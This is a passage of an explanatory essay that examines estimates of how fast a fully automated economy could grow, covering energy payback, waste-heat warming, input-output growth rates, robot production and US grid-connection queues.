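Binder allows for decades of engineering progress, and some parts are far from ready. Nobody yet makes perovskite tandem cells, the two-layer type in his panel, on a large commercial scale. The best laboratory cells reach 28% efficiency, and factory-made panels would normally do worse. One catalyst in the iron-air battery has worked for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Simpler catalysts would reduce the battery's efficiency to about 50%, but this would not change the result much.

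During rapid growth, the system would grow almost as fast even if panels lasted only six months. With a doubling time of 16 days, only about one panel in 2,400 would be older than that. Durability would become important once growth slowed and most of the panels were no longer new.

AI models also produced much of the estimate. Claude Opus 4.7, made by Anthropic, helped develop the design. Its successor, Opus 4.8, sized the lightest plant for each production step and estimated how long it would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important plants with the US industries that do similar work today. Today's versions take at most about six times as long to break even as the plants in the design, except for trucks, which take 19 times as long because they run for only part of the day. If the factories needed as much capital as present ones, the doubling time would be 32 days before adding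 delays.

The thin solar equipment is a much larger departure from current practice. Its panels, cables and converters together generate the energy used to make them in 1.7 days, about 200 times as fast as today's solar farms. Binder thinks an energy payback time of around ten days for the full system is fairly robust because many parts contribute to it, so an error in one would have little effect. But an error that affects every part, such as underestimating how much material the equipment needs to last a year outdoors, could still change the estimate a lot. If everything in the system took five times as much energy to make, the equation above would give a doubling time of 44 days, and at 20 times as much it would give about five months. A forecast for the first years of automation should therefore start from the energy payback time of existing solar farms, about 1 to 1.6 years, and treat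 16 days as a possible result of much later engineering.

### Fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar

Fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first. Binder calculates that an automated economy using today's mix of energy sources could grow more than twice as fast as one running on present-day solar farms. But rapid growth would soon exhaust these fuels. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate the remaining resources of each fuel and put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year. If resources would last *N* years at the present rate of use, they would last ln(1 + *gN*)/*g* years if use grew at a rate *g*. The table applies this formula to an economy that doubles its energy use every year and gets all its energy from one source.

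| Fuel | Supply at present energy use | Supply if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, in today's reactors | 9 years | 3 years |
| Coal, oil and gas | 1,000 years | 9 years |
| Deuterium from seawater, for fusion | 25 billion years | 34 years |

Carbon dioxide would become a problem well before the coal ran out. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) puts emissions from fossil fuels and industry at 38.6 billion tonnes in 2024. If these doubled every year, they would total about 1,700 billion tonnes after five years, or 45 years' worth at the 2024 rate. *Three years of carbon budget left* (National Sustainability News) reports that the world could emit only 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 before committing to 1.5°C of warming. If emissions doubled every year, that budget would last about 20 months.

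Binder estimates that fossil, nuclear and solar power plants could each produce the energy used to build them within days to weeks if their builders came close to the physical limits. For nuclear power, construction time is the larger obstacle. Suppose a reactor could produce that energy in two weeks, but its builders had used it an average of 2.5 years before start-up, as in a steady five-year project. Reactor capacity could then double in about seven months, rather than the ten days possible without the delay. Binder expects fusion plants, if they ever work commercially, to take even longer to build.

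Each hectare of solar panels can supply power as soon as it is connected, and using sunlight today doesn't reduce the amount available tomorrow. Wind and hydropower aren't depleted by use either, but Binder considers them too limited in scale. A planner who wants to expand quickly might still use fossil fuels to build the solar factories for the first few doublings.

### How much heat the Earth can lose

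Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy that does useful work in a motor or a computer. Waste heat is therefore close to total energy use, which is 633 exajoules a year or 20 terawatts (TW), rather than the 14 TW that reaches final users. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, 20 TW comes to 0.04 watts per square metre.

Six doublings would raise energy use to 1,280 TW. If all of it came from fuels or fusion, the heat would average 2.5 watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1750 traps a similar amount, 2.37 watts, according to Forster and colleagues. All human influences on the climate together come to 3.10 watts and had caused 1.37°C of warming by 2025. Fusion would avoid carbon emissions, but its heat could still warm the climate directly, as Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019)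 point out in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from the balance between the heat the Earth receives and the heat it radiates. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For waste heat of *Q* watts per square metre, the temperature rise is

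Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1],

where 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin and 238 is the sunlight the planet absorbs, in watts per square metre.

| Doublings from today | Energy use | Waste heat per square metre | Warming by this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 watts | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 2.5 watts | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 TW | 20 watts | 6°C |
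| 12 | 81,920 TW | 161 watts | 40°C |

The formula probably underestimates warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would amplify the warming. When tested on the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44–0.54°C. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6°C might be enough to cause biodiversity to collapse globally. At about 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space.

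World energy use has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1964. At that rate, six doublings would take almost two centuries. They would take six years if energy use doubled every year, and just over three months with Binder's doubling time of 16 days. The full warming would arrive later, because the oceans heat up slowly.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before then. The growth rate is also questionable, because it comes from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but the calculation applies it to all energy use from the start.

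Waste heat would affect industrial regions sooner than the world as a whole. Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat* quotes an older study that puts waste heat at 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. Six doublings of energy use, with the same geographic distribution, would raise these figures to 25 and 44 watts per square metre.

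Solar power adds less heat because the sunlight was already reaching the Earth. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* explains that nearly all sunlight captured on Earth ends up as heat, so a panel adds heat only if it absorbs light that the ground would have reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to at most about 30% of the power they supply.

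Real panels are less efficient, so they cover more ground for the same power. The heat added per unit of electricity is roughly the difference in reflectivity between ground and panel, divided by the panel's efficiency. Binder's site receives 200 watts per square metre and delivers 40 as electricity. If the panel reflects 10% of the light and the ground reflected 15%, the panel absorbs an extra 10 watts, a quarter of the electricity it delivers. On bright sand that reflected 30%, it absorbs an extra 40 watts, as much as it delivers. A nuclear or fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. Solar power therefore adds less heat than such a plant even in a bright desert, and much less on dark ground.

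The advantage would disappear if satellites or mirrors in space sent down sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth, because that energy would add to the planet's heat just as fusion does.

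## Calculating how fast automated factories could build more factories

Payback times limit how fast a single industry, such as power or steel, can grow. But the limit for a whole economy depends on everything its industries buy from one another and on how fast they can all expand together.

### What an input-output table records

An input-output table is an official account of what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entries for aluminium smelting list the electricity, ore and machining that smelters bought. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, according to Binder, he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the tables from the results. This takes so long that the latest set covers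 2017. The entries are in dollars, but most industries are defined narrowly enough that dollar amounts track physical quantities, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, fairly closely. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

Suppose an economy reinvests everything it makes and trades with nobody. Its output then has three uses:

output = inputs used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

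In symbols, this is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* contains the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. *B* contains the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output, such as the presses in a car factory, and *D* contains the part of that capital that wears out each year. An industry that grows at a rate *g* has to add *g* times its existing capital every year, which gives the last term. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth that such an economy can sustain, now called the von Neumann growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that the economy needs to grow that fast.

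### Two industries worked by hand

A hypothetical economy has one industry that makes materials and another that makes machines. To make one unit of materials a year, a producer uses up 0.2 units of materials and needs 2 machines. To make one machine a year, a factory uses up 0.5 units of materials and needs 0.75 machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Start with 100 units of materials a year. Materials producers use 20 of them, which leaves 80 for the machine factories, enough for 160 machines. The materials plants contain 200 machines and the machine factories contain 120, or 320 in total. Of the 160 new machines, 32 replace worn-out ones and 128 are additions, so

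*g* = 128 / 320 = 0.40 a year,

and the economy doubles in 1.7 years. It can keep growing at this rate as long as both industries expand in proportion.

If households took 64 of the 128 additional machines for their own use, the growth rate would halve. If every plant instead ran for twice as many hours, the same output would need only 160 existing machines. Of the 160 new machines built each year, 16 would replace worn-out ones and 144 would be additions, so growth would rise to 0.90 a year. Growth more than doubles because the example assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however much they are used. If wear doubled with use, growth would be 0.80.

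### The result for the American economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies this method to 398 American industries, which together use about $34 trillion of capital, including public roads, water systems and power utilities. In the calculation, each industry keeps its 2017 production methods, but robots and computers do all the work. If that work cost nothing and plants kept their current hours, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year.

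Binder then adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it replaces about four employees who each cost $70,000 a year. It pays for itself in six weeks. A computer server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. If matching a human brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, one server replaces about 130 workers and pays for itself in 17 days, although Binder's text gives about a week. The brain estimate is very uncertain, with plausible values spanning four orders of magnitude.

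These costs reduce growth only from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, Binder's figures imply that growth would fall to 0.33 a year and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. This doesn't support his claim in his later essay that even a tenfold increase in these costs would make no significant difference.

Longer operating hours matter more than cheap robots. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, with plants staffed day and night but still stopping for maintenance. At that level of production, the growth rate is 0.79 a year, using central cost estimates for robots and computing. If plants never stopped, it would be 1.26. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two, since robots can change tools faster than people but equipment still has to cool.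 The table shows how the growth rate falls as he adds each cost or delay.

| Cumulative assumptions | Current plant use | Emergency plant use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice the capital for mines, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 for structures | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
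| Households consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time with all of these | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

An economy growing at the maximum rate would consist largely of heavy industry. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4%.

The result doesn't depend much on American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries, but left out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data looked unreliable. The other 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. He found no reliable figures for China, which is the most important omission for metals. He expects that China would grow somewhat faster, because its industries use more labour and less machinery.

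### Electricity, delays and consumption

Binder also calculates growth if the economy stopped burning fossil fuels. At emergency plant use, and without counting delays, growth would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar farms and four hours of battery storage. Both figures use costs projected for 2030. Binder accepts a reader's objection that four hours of storage is too little, so the solar figure is probably too high.

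The third row of the table is meant to cover both the switch to renewable power and poorer ores, but it lowers growth only to 0.70. For an automated economy that runs on solar power with today's techniques, 0.45 is therefore a better starting point. Delays as long as Binder assumes would reduce that to roughly 0.40, a doubling time of about 1.7 years.

Delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. In an economy with a single industry, suppose a dollar of capital produces *k* dollars of new capital a year, each of which waits *τ* years before it starts to work. The capital that enters service today was paid for out of the output of *τ* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e<sup>*gτ*</sup>. The growth rate therefore satisfies

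*g* = *k*e<sup>−*gτ*</sup>.

With *k* = 1 and no delay, *g* is 1 a year. A delay of six months reduces it to 0.70, and a delay of two years to 0.43. If an invention doubled *k*, *g* with the two-year delay would rise only to 0.60. An economy with a longer delay gains less from more productive machines.

In Binder's full model, structures and equipment each make up about half of the capital. With a delay of about five weeks for equipment, growth at emergency plant use is 0.66 a year if the average delay for structures is six months and 0.48 if it is two years. Binder takes the average delay to be about half of the construction time, because builders install some of the materials near the end. The six months in the table correspond to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, far less than the usual one to two years. Binder leaves out the time customers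 spend in a queue. He counts only the three months a large transformer spends in production, although buyers now wait years for one.

How much people would consume is harder to estimate. The standard economic model of saving, named after Frank Ramsey, gives the growth rate that best balances consumption now against consumption later:

growth = (*g* − *ρ*) / *θ*,

where *g* is the von Neumann rate, *ρ* measures impatience and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of *θ* range from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists gave an average of 1.35. If impatience is negligible, people would choose between half of the maximum growth rate and all of it. The last step in the table, which cuts growth by 40–50%, is near the low end of that range.

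Binder adds that competition would increase saving. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. This argument applies to governments and companies that want to outgrow each other, but less to countries whose voters would prefer houses to more factories.

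A commenter in the forum discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* thinks that with today's technology, multiplying the capital stock by ten in ten years would be far too expensive. That increase would take growth of 0.23 a year, the slowest figure in the table. Much of the disagreement with Binder is about labour, which Binder's calculation assumes is not an obstacle. Today, plant is expensive partly because people have to build it, and ten times as much of it would stand idle without people to run it.

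### Faster methods, including old ones

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, but an automated economy would reverse this. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much producers could gain by adapting, without inventing anything. It starts from a rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes emergency plant use and the fastest demonstrated building times for each industry.

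Removing everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs, raises growth to 0.88 a year. Binder is most confident about this step. He then assumes that AI manages every plant well, that manufacturers build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and that they use more robot labour and less specialised machinery. Together, the four changes raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year. The higher figure relies on Claude's rough estimates of how much cheaper manufacturers could make each type of equipment, which are not based on measurements.

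Older methods would allow even faster growth. The von Neumann rate calculated from US input-output tables, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne. With cheap robots, a 1947 steel mill that needs fifty workers and little equipment is a better investment than a 2017 mill that needs five workers and far more equipment. Binder found 97 products similar enough to compare across the years, and his model uses the cheapest method for each from five sets of tables. Combined with the other changes, this gives a growth rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year, or a doubling time of about five months.

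His central range is 1 to 2 a year, and he doubts that existing or historical methods could go much faster. The range doesn't include costlier mining, which he hasn't recalculated for the new methods. The comparison also becomes weaker as it covers more products. Tonnes of aluminium can be compared directly across years, but for many machines he has to compare inflation-adjusted sales.

An engineer who read the essay estimated that a shrunken self-copying machine shop would have a doubling time of about five weeks. The engineer argues that most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small shop would copy itself many times before building full-sized equipment. The engineer calls this a much cruder analysis than Binder's.

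### Getting from today's economy to a fast-growing one

The von Neumann rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries. In the two-industry example, suppose 260 of the 320 machines were instead in materials plants and the other 60 in machine factories. The economy would then make 130 units of materials and 80 machines a year. Households would get the 64 units of materials that industry couldn't use. Of the 80 new machines, 32 would replace worn-out ones, leaving only 48 for growth, so the economy would grow at 0.15 a year instead of 0.40. To reach the von Neumann rate, it would first have to put most of its new machines into machine factories.

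A simple formula gives a first estimate of how long the change would take. Suppose investors start a fully automated sector from nothing, and each year the rest of the economy gives it a share *s* of its output *Y*. The sector reinvests everything, so its capital *K* grows at the von Neumann rate *g* in addition to what it receives:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*.

With no capital at the start and *Y* constant, the solution is

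*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1).

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes *v* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year (the capital-output ratio), this happens when *K* = *vY*. Solving for the time gives

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gv*/*s*).

Americans put about 13% of GDP into structures, equipment and housing, which is roughly the most that could be redirected. With *s* = 0.13, *g* = 0.56 and *v* = 3, output doubles after 4.7 years. Investing only 0.1% of GDP, 130 times less, would increase this to 13 years, which is less than three times as long. The growth rate has a stronger effect. Halving it to 0.28 increases the doubling time from 4.7 to 7.2 years. These estimates may be slightly too long, because a sector that can grow by 0.56 a year has to produce more per dollar of capital than today's economy does. A capital-output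 ratio of 1.8, the highest consistent with that growth, would give 3.9 years instead of 4.7.

Binder also models the change in each of 71 broader industries. In the model, a planner decides each year where to invest, while households keep consuming what they consume today. Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and new power plants need a lot of capital. The table shows when output reaches each multiple of today's level if new plants and equipment work immediately.

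| Utilities output | Current plant use | Emergency plant use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If plants run at emergency levels, realistic delays and saving rates lengthen the first doubling to between four and five years. For example, if the economy reinvests half of its output and new plant is delayed by six months, utilities double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand fast enough to use it. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, since much of the surplus is housing.

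These times start from the day machines can do every job, and they assume investors respond immediately. If companies had already automated much of their work by then, the first doubling would be shorter. But early automated construction crews might be slower than the model assumes.

### How many robots there would be

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into stages and begin earlier, while people still do the physical work. In their first stage, AI directs workers through cameras and headsets, plans the work of whole factories and coordinates large projects. They estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, firms would become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people who lost office jobs took up manual work. Multiplying these factors and rounding down gives ten times today's physical output.

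The factor for firms looks too high. Davidson and Hadshar compare average firms with the best and assume AI can close most of the gap. Binder uses similar data but attributes only about a third of the spread among manufacturing plants to things AI could change, such as management, research and worker training. On his figures, an average plant that matched a very good one in those respects would produce about 12% more. Tenfold output would also need far more ore, electricity and equipment. Better-directed workers could use existing machines more fully, but a furnace that already runs day and night can't produce ten times as much steel.

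In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Besides comparing manufacturing capital with yearly output, as described earlier, they estimate how soon a robot could earn back the cost of building it. A robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year would take five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, because robot makers would have to build new factories and would pay heavily to build them in weeks. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers shortens the estimate to about a year. They give this method less weight than the capital comparison, which also suggests a year or less.

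Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the population would double infinitely many times within six years, so some other limit must stop it. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

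Robot production starts from a low base. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made by 2025, even including small companion robots, and the world's stock of factory robots had taken six years to double. According to Binder, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. It also found that established types of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months.

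Even if manufacturers had made 100,000 humanoids in 2025 alone, reaching 5 million a year by 2030 would mean doubling production every 10.6 months, and reaching 15 million would mean doubling it every 8.3 months. So only the lower end of Epoch AI's range is compatible with the growth of earlier robots. Price is a smaller obstacle, since Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

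If plants run at emergency levels, Binder's model passes 20 million robots about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Growing from 100,000 to 20 million robots in four years takes 7.6 doublings, or one about every six months. Car factories could make this possible by switching to robot production, since the parts are similar. Otherwise, robot makers would need to expand a great deal before full automation.

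### Parts the system cannot make itself

A self-reproducing production system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. Binder's equations assume complete closure because they treat the American economy as one that neither imports nor exports, and that makes every input itself at average American cost. In reality, the United States imports many of its refined minerals and its most advanced chips.

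Even a small gap in closure eventually stops growth from compounding. If a system makes a share *c* of the inputs to its new plant (its closure), and outside suppliers can provide parts worth *m* a year, the system can build new plant worth at most *m*/(1 − *c*) a year. With 95% closure, $50 billion of outside parts a year would support $1 trillion of new plant. Raising closure to 99% would support $5 trillion, only 2.3 doublings more. For growth to keep compounding after that, the outside suppliers have to grow as fast as the system, or the system has to start making the missing parts itself.

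Advanced chips are the most likely gap in this calculation. Readers of Binder's first essay suggested that cutting-edge chip production might double too slowly, and one singled out extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Binder replied that chips account for too little of the total capital to hold back an economy already organised for rapid growth, and that producers can make up for long lead times by starting more production. He accepted that he might be missing a problem because chips are "hidden within a larger sector".

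His tables make this a serious possibility because they record purchases for 398 industries but capital for only about 70 broad groups. He gives each industry its group's average, so he treats a chip factory as needing no more capital per dollar of output than other electronics makers. The tables don't list any single type of lithography machine. Averaging can also make growth look slower. For the United States, tables with 45 industries give a growth rate of 0.54 a year, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables. Neither set would show a machine that only a few specialists know how to build.

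Binder's reply about capital shares accounts for chips becoming expensive, but not for the possibility that nobody can supply them in time. The argument that mining is too small to matter has the same weakness. Robot makers could use older types of chip, which are easier to produce in quantity, if the AI that controls the robots runs well enough on them. That depends on how much computing it takes to do a worker's job. Binder concedes that growth would slow a lot if it took a thousand times his central estimate. A data centre would then need almost 50 years to pay for itself by replacing workers, so companies would keep the workers. However, he expects computing costs to fall quickly.

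### What a possible growth rate says about a likely one

Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder describes the result as conditional. He argues that if AI can fully automate the economy, economists who expect a few extra percentage points of growth are wrong by an order of magnitude. Their forecasts amount to a prediction that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right.

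Binder's estimate is conservative about technology but is a maximum in other respects. It assumes that every industry expands in the right proportion, that suppliers have no backlog, and that a planner with perfect foresight makes the investment decisions, so nobody builds the wrong plant. An economy with all the automation Binder assumes could still grow much more slowly than 0.59 a year.

Forecasters can use his figure as the growth rate to expect if all those conditions hold, and then separately estimate how likely the conditions are. Suppose someone thinks full automation by 2045 is 40% likely and, if it happens, a build-out near the maximum rate is 30% likely. The chance of both is 12%. Better input-output tables would make the growth rate more accurate without changing either probability.

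## Adding construction, equipment queues, grid connections and permits

Binder's growth rates assume that suppliers have no backlog and that a finished plant gets power immediately. Neither was true for developers of AI data centres in 2025 and 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* attributes their missed dates to late power rather than a lack of customers or capital. Data centres need the same kinds of turbines, transformers and power lines as steelworks, so their delays are a fair guide to what heavy industry would face if it tried to grow quickly.

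### Building time and waiting time

Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Few large projects come close to that speed, and most struggle to meet even an ordinary schedule. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their deadline. Solar farms went over budget by an average of 1%, and nuclear power plants by 120%. Solar crews install the same parts thousands of times, while each nuclear plant is close to a one-off.

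Overruns matter more when projects depend on one another. Suppose a steelworks needs a mine, a railway, a port and a power line, and each has a 70% chance of opening on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all four open on time is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%.

Waiting time is the part of a lead time when nobody is making or building anything for the customer. It makes up most of the lead time for a large transformer. Waiting before construction starts ties up little material, and a developer who plans ahead can overlap it with other work. Waiting after construction slows growth more, because a finished factory that stands without power for two years slows growth as much as one that takes two years longer to build.

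### Equipment queues

GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, takes firm orders and reservations for production slots. GE Vernova (2025) expected the two together to reach 80 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2025. By October 2026, the company expected to end that year with at least 130 GW, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that its chief executive, Scott Strazik, now expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027. The company would then have sold all its output through 2032.

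The wait for a new customer is roughly the backlog divided by yearly output. GE Vernova plans to make 30 GW of gas equipment a year by 2030, and at that rate a 150 GW backlog would take five years to clear. If output started at 30 GW a year and doubled every year, the same backlog would take two and a half years. Building each turbine more quickly would help mainly by letting the factory finish more of them each year, and the few months saved on a single machine would matter much less.

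A company with a five-year backlog has an obvious reason to expand further, but it may hesitate because a larger factory would clear the backlog sooner. At 60 GW a year, GE Vernova would work through 150 GW in two and a half years, so over five years half of its output would depend on orders that nobody has placed yet. About 60 of the 150 GW would be mostly slot reservations, which are less firm than orders. Strazik says the industry has never experienced a market like this one. He isn't capping output at 30 GW, but he sees no need to invest more to meet present demand.

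Factories also take time to reach full output. GE Vernova expects to have about 80% of the equipment for its expansion in place by the end of 2027, and new machines typically need another six to 12 months to reach planned production. Turbine makers must train workers and find suppliers of specialised parts such as blades and large castings. Those suppliers face the same risk of building too much. Robots could ease the labour shortage but would not make future orders more certain.

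Customers can take over some of that risk by paying early. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the price of just under 8 GW of equipment for a SoftBank project in Ohio, although shipments will not increase much until 2028 and 2029.

Transformer production takes similarly long to expand. GE Vernova completed its purchase of the transformer maker Prolec in February 2026 and expects its investments in those factories to raise output substantially in 2028. So even a company that already has the buildings, designs and staff needs about two years to add much capacity.

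### How a large user gets a grid connection

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes the clearest account of the process. It applies to any site with a peak demand of at least 75 megawatts (MW, or million watts). ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes these steps:

1. The customer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, giving its peak demand, its starting date and a schedule for increasing its use.
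2. The line company and ERCOT agree on the studies to run and on which other planned projects to include.
3. The line company simulates the grid with the new user connected. It checks for overloaded lines, for instability after a fault and for dangerous short-circuit currents.
4. ERCOT reviews the results and decides how much power the grid can supply by the requested date. The customer may have to wait for upgrades before using the rest.
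5. The customer signs the contracts, provides the money or financial security and tells the line company to start building. It has 180 days to do this.
6. ERCOT adds the site to its model of the grid, checks the measuring equipment and tests in simulation how the site would react to voltage disturbances. Then it approves the switch-on.

ERCOT's deadlines for reviewing the studies add up to at most 40 working days, or eight weeks. Construction and repeated studies take longer. The line company generally starts building new lines only at the fifth step, after the studies are finished. When another large project nearby becomes definite, the company may have to repeat its studies to include that project.

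Repeat studies became common as applications grew in number and size. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that the old system suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects. In early 2026, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counted 137 new applications, averaging about 1 GW each. ERCOT therefore decided to study projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Under the plan in ERCOT (2026), customers had to submit their documents by 10 July 2026, would learn in spring 2027 how much power they could have, and would get a final transmission plan that autumn. The wait from the document deadline to the final plan is more than 14 months, and construction of the upgrades comes after that.

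### What the queue says about demand

Texas had 63 GW of large users in its grid-connection queue at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 the queue held 474 GW, so it had doubled about every six and a half months since the end of 2024. The highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is slightly over 90 GW.

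Actual use grew much more slowly. Large users that ERCOT had observed in operation accounted for 5.3 GW in November 2025 and 5.9 GW the following April. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the April figure and reports that 321 of the 446 GW then in the queue had no completed studies with ERCOT. Applying costs little compared with building, and a developer unsure where it will get power first can apply in several places. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

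ERCOT's provisional sorting in September gives a better idea of serious demand, as reported in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

| Category for Batch Zero | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Already studied enough to keep its place | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Needs study as part of the group | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Must wait for a later group | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top category accounts for only 13% of the power in the table, but it would add more than 70% to the state's record peak demand if every project used its full allowance at once.

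Other regions also have long waits. The Virginia utility Dominion said in 2024 that connecting a large customer could take up to seven years, compared with three to four before (Axios, 2024).

### Power plants have a queue of their own

New power stations go through similar studies, because the power they send out can also overload lines. At the end of June 2026, proposed plants totaling 1,919 GW were waiting to connect to the grid across the United States, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Plants that started operating in the first half of the year had applied a median of 4.8 years earlier, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025.

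Many applicants never get that far. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, began a round of studies in January 2024 with 306 projects. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) shows that 216 reached the second phase and 130, or 42%, reached the third. A project that went through all three phases would have spent about 15 months in the main studies. The average time from application to operation in PJM rose from less than two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025, according to an analysis by the research organisation RMI, cited in Quartz (2026). Most of that time must therefore go to other things, such as waiting for the main studies to start, raising money, getting permits and building.

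A withdrawal doesn't always mean that a project has failed. Of the 245 GW that left the national queue in the first half of 2026, PJM removed 43 GW because its new process required old applicants to apply again. Real withdrawals are also coming sooner, after a median of 21 months instead of 40 in 2024, which Interconnection.fyi attributes to federal rules that encourage earlier decisions. These shorter queues save time for the remaining projects without requiring new power lines.

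The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is trying to speed up grid connections for large users. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to propose reforms, according to RMI. In *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, FERC asks whether users that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power could get their connection studies within 60 days. The orders don't set one national procedure, so improvements will probably arrive region by region.

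### The Texas pause

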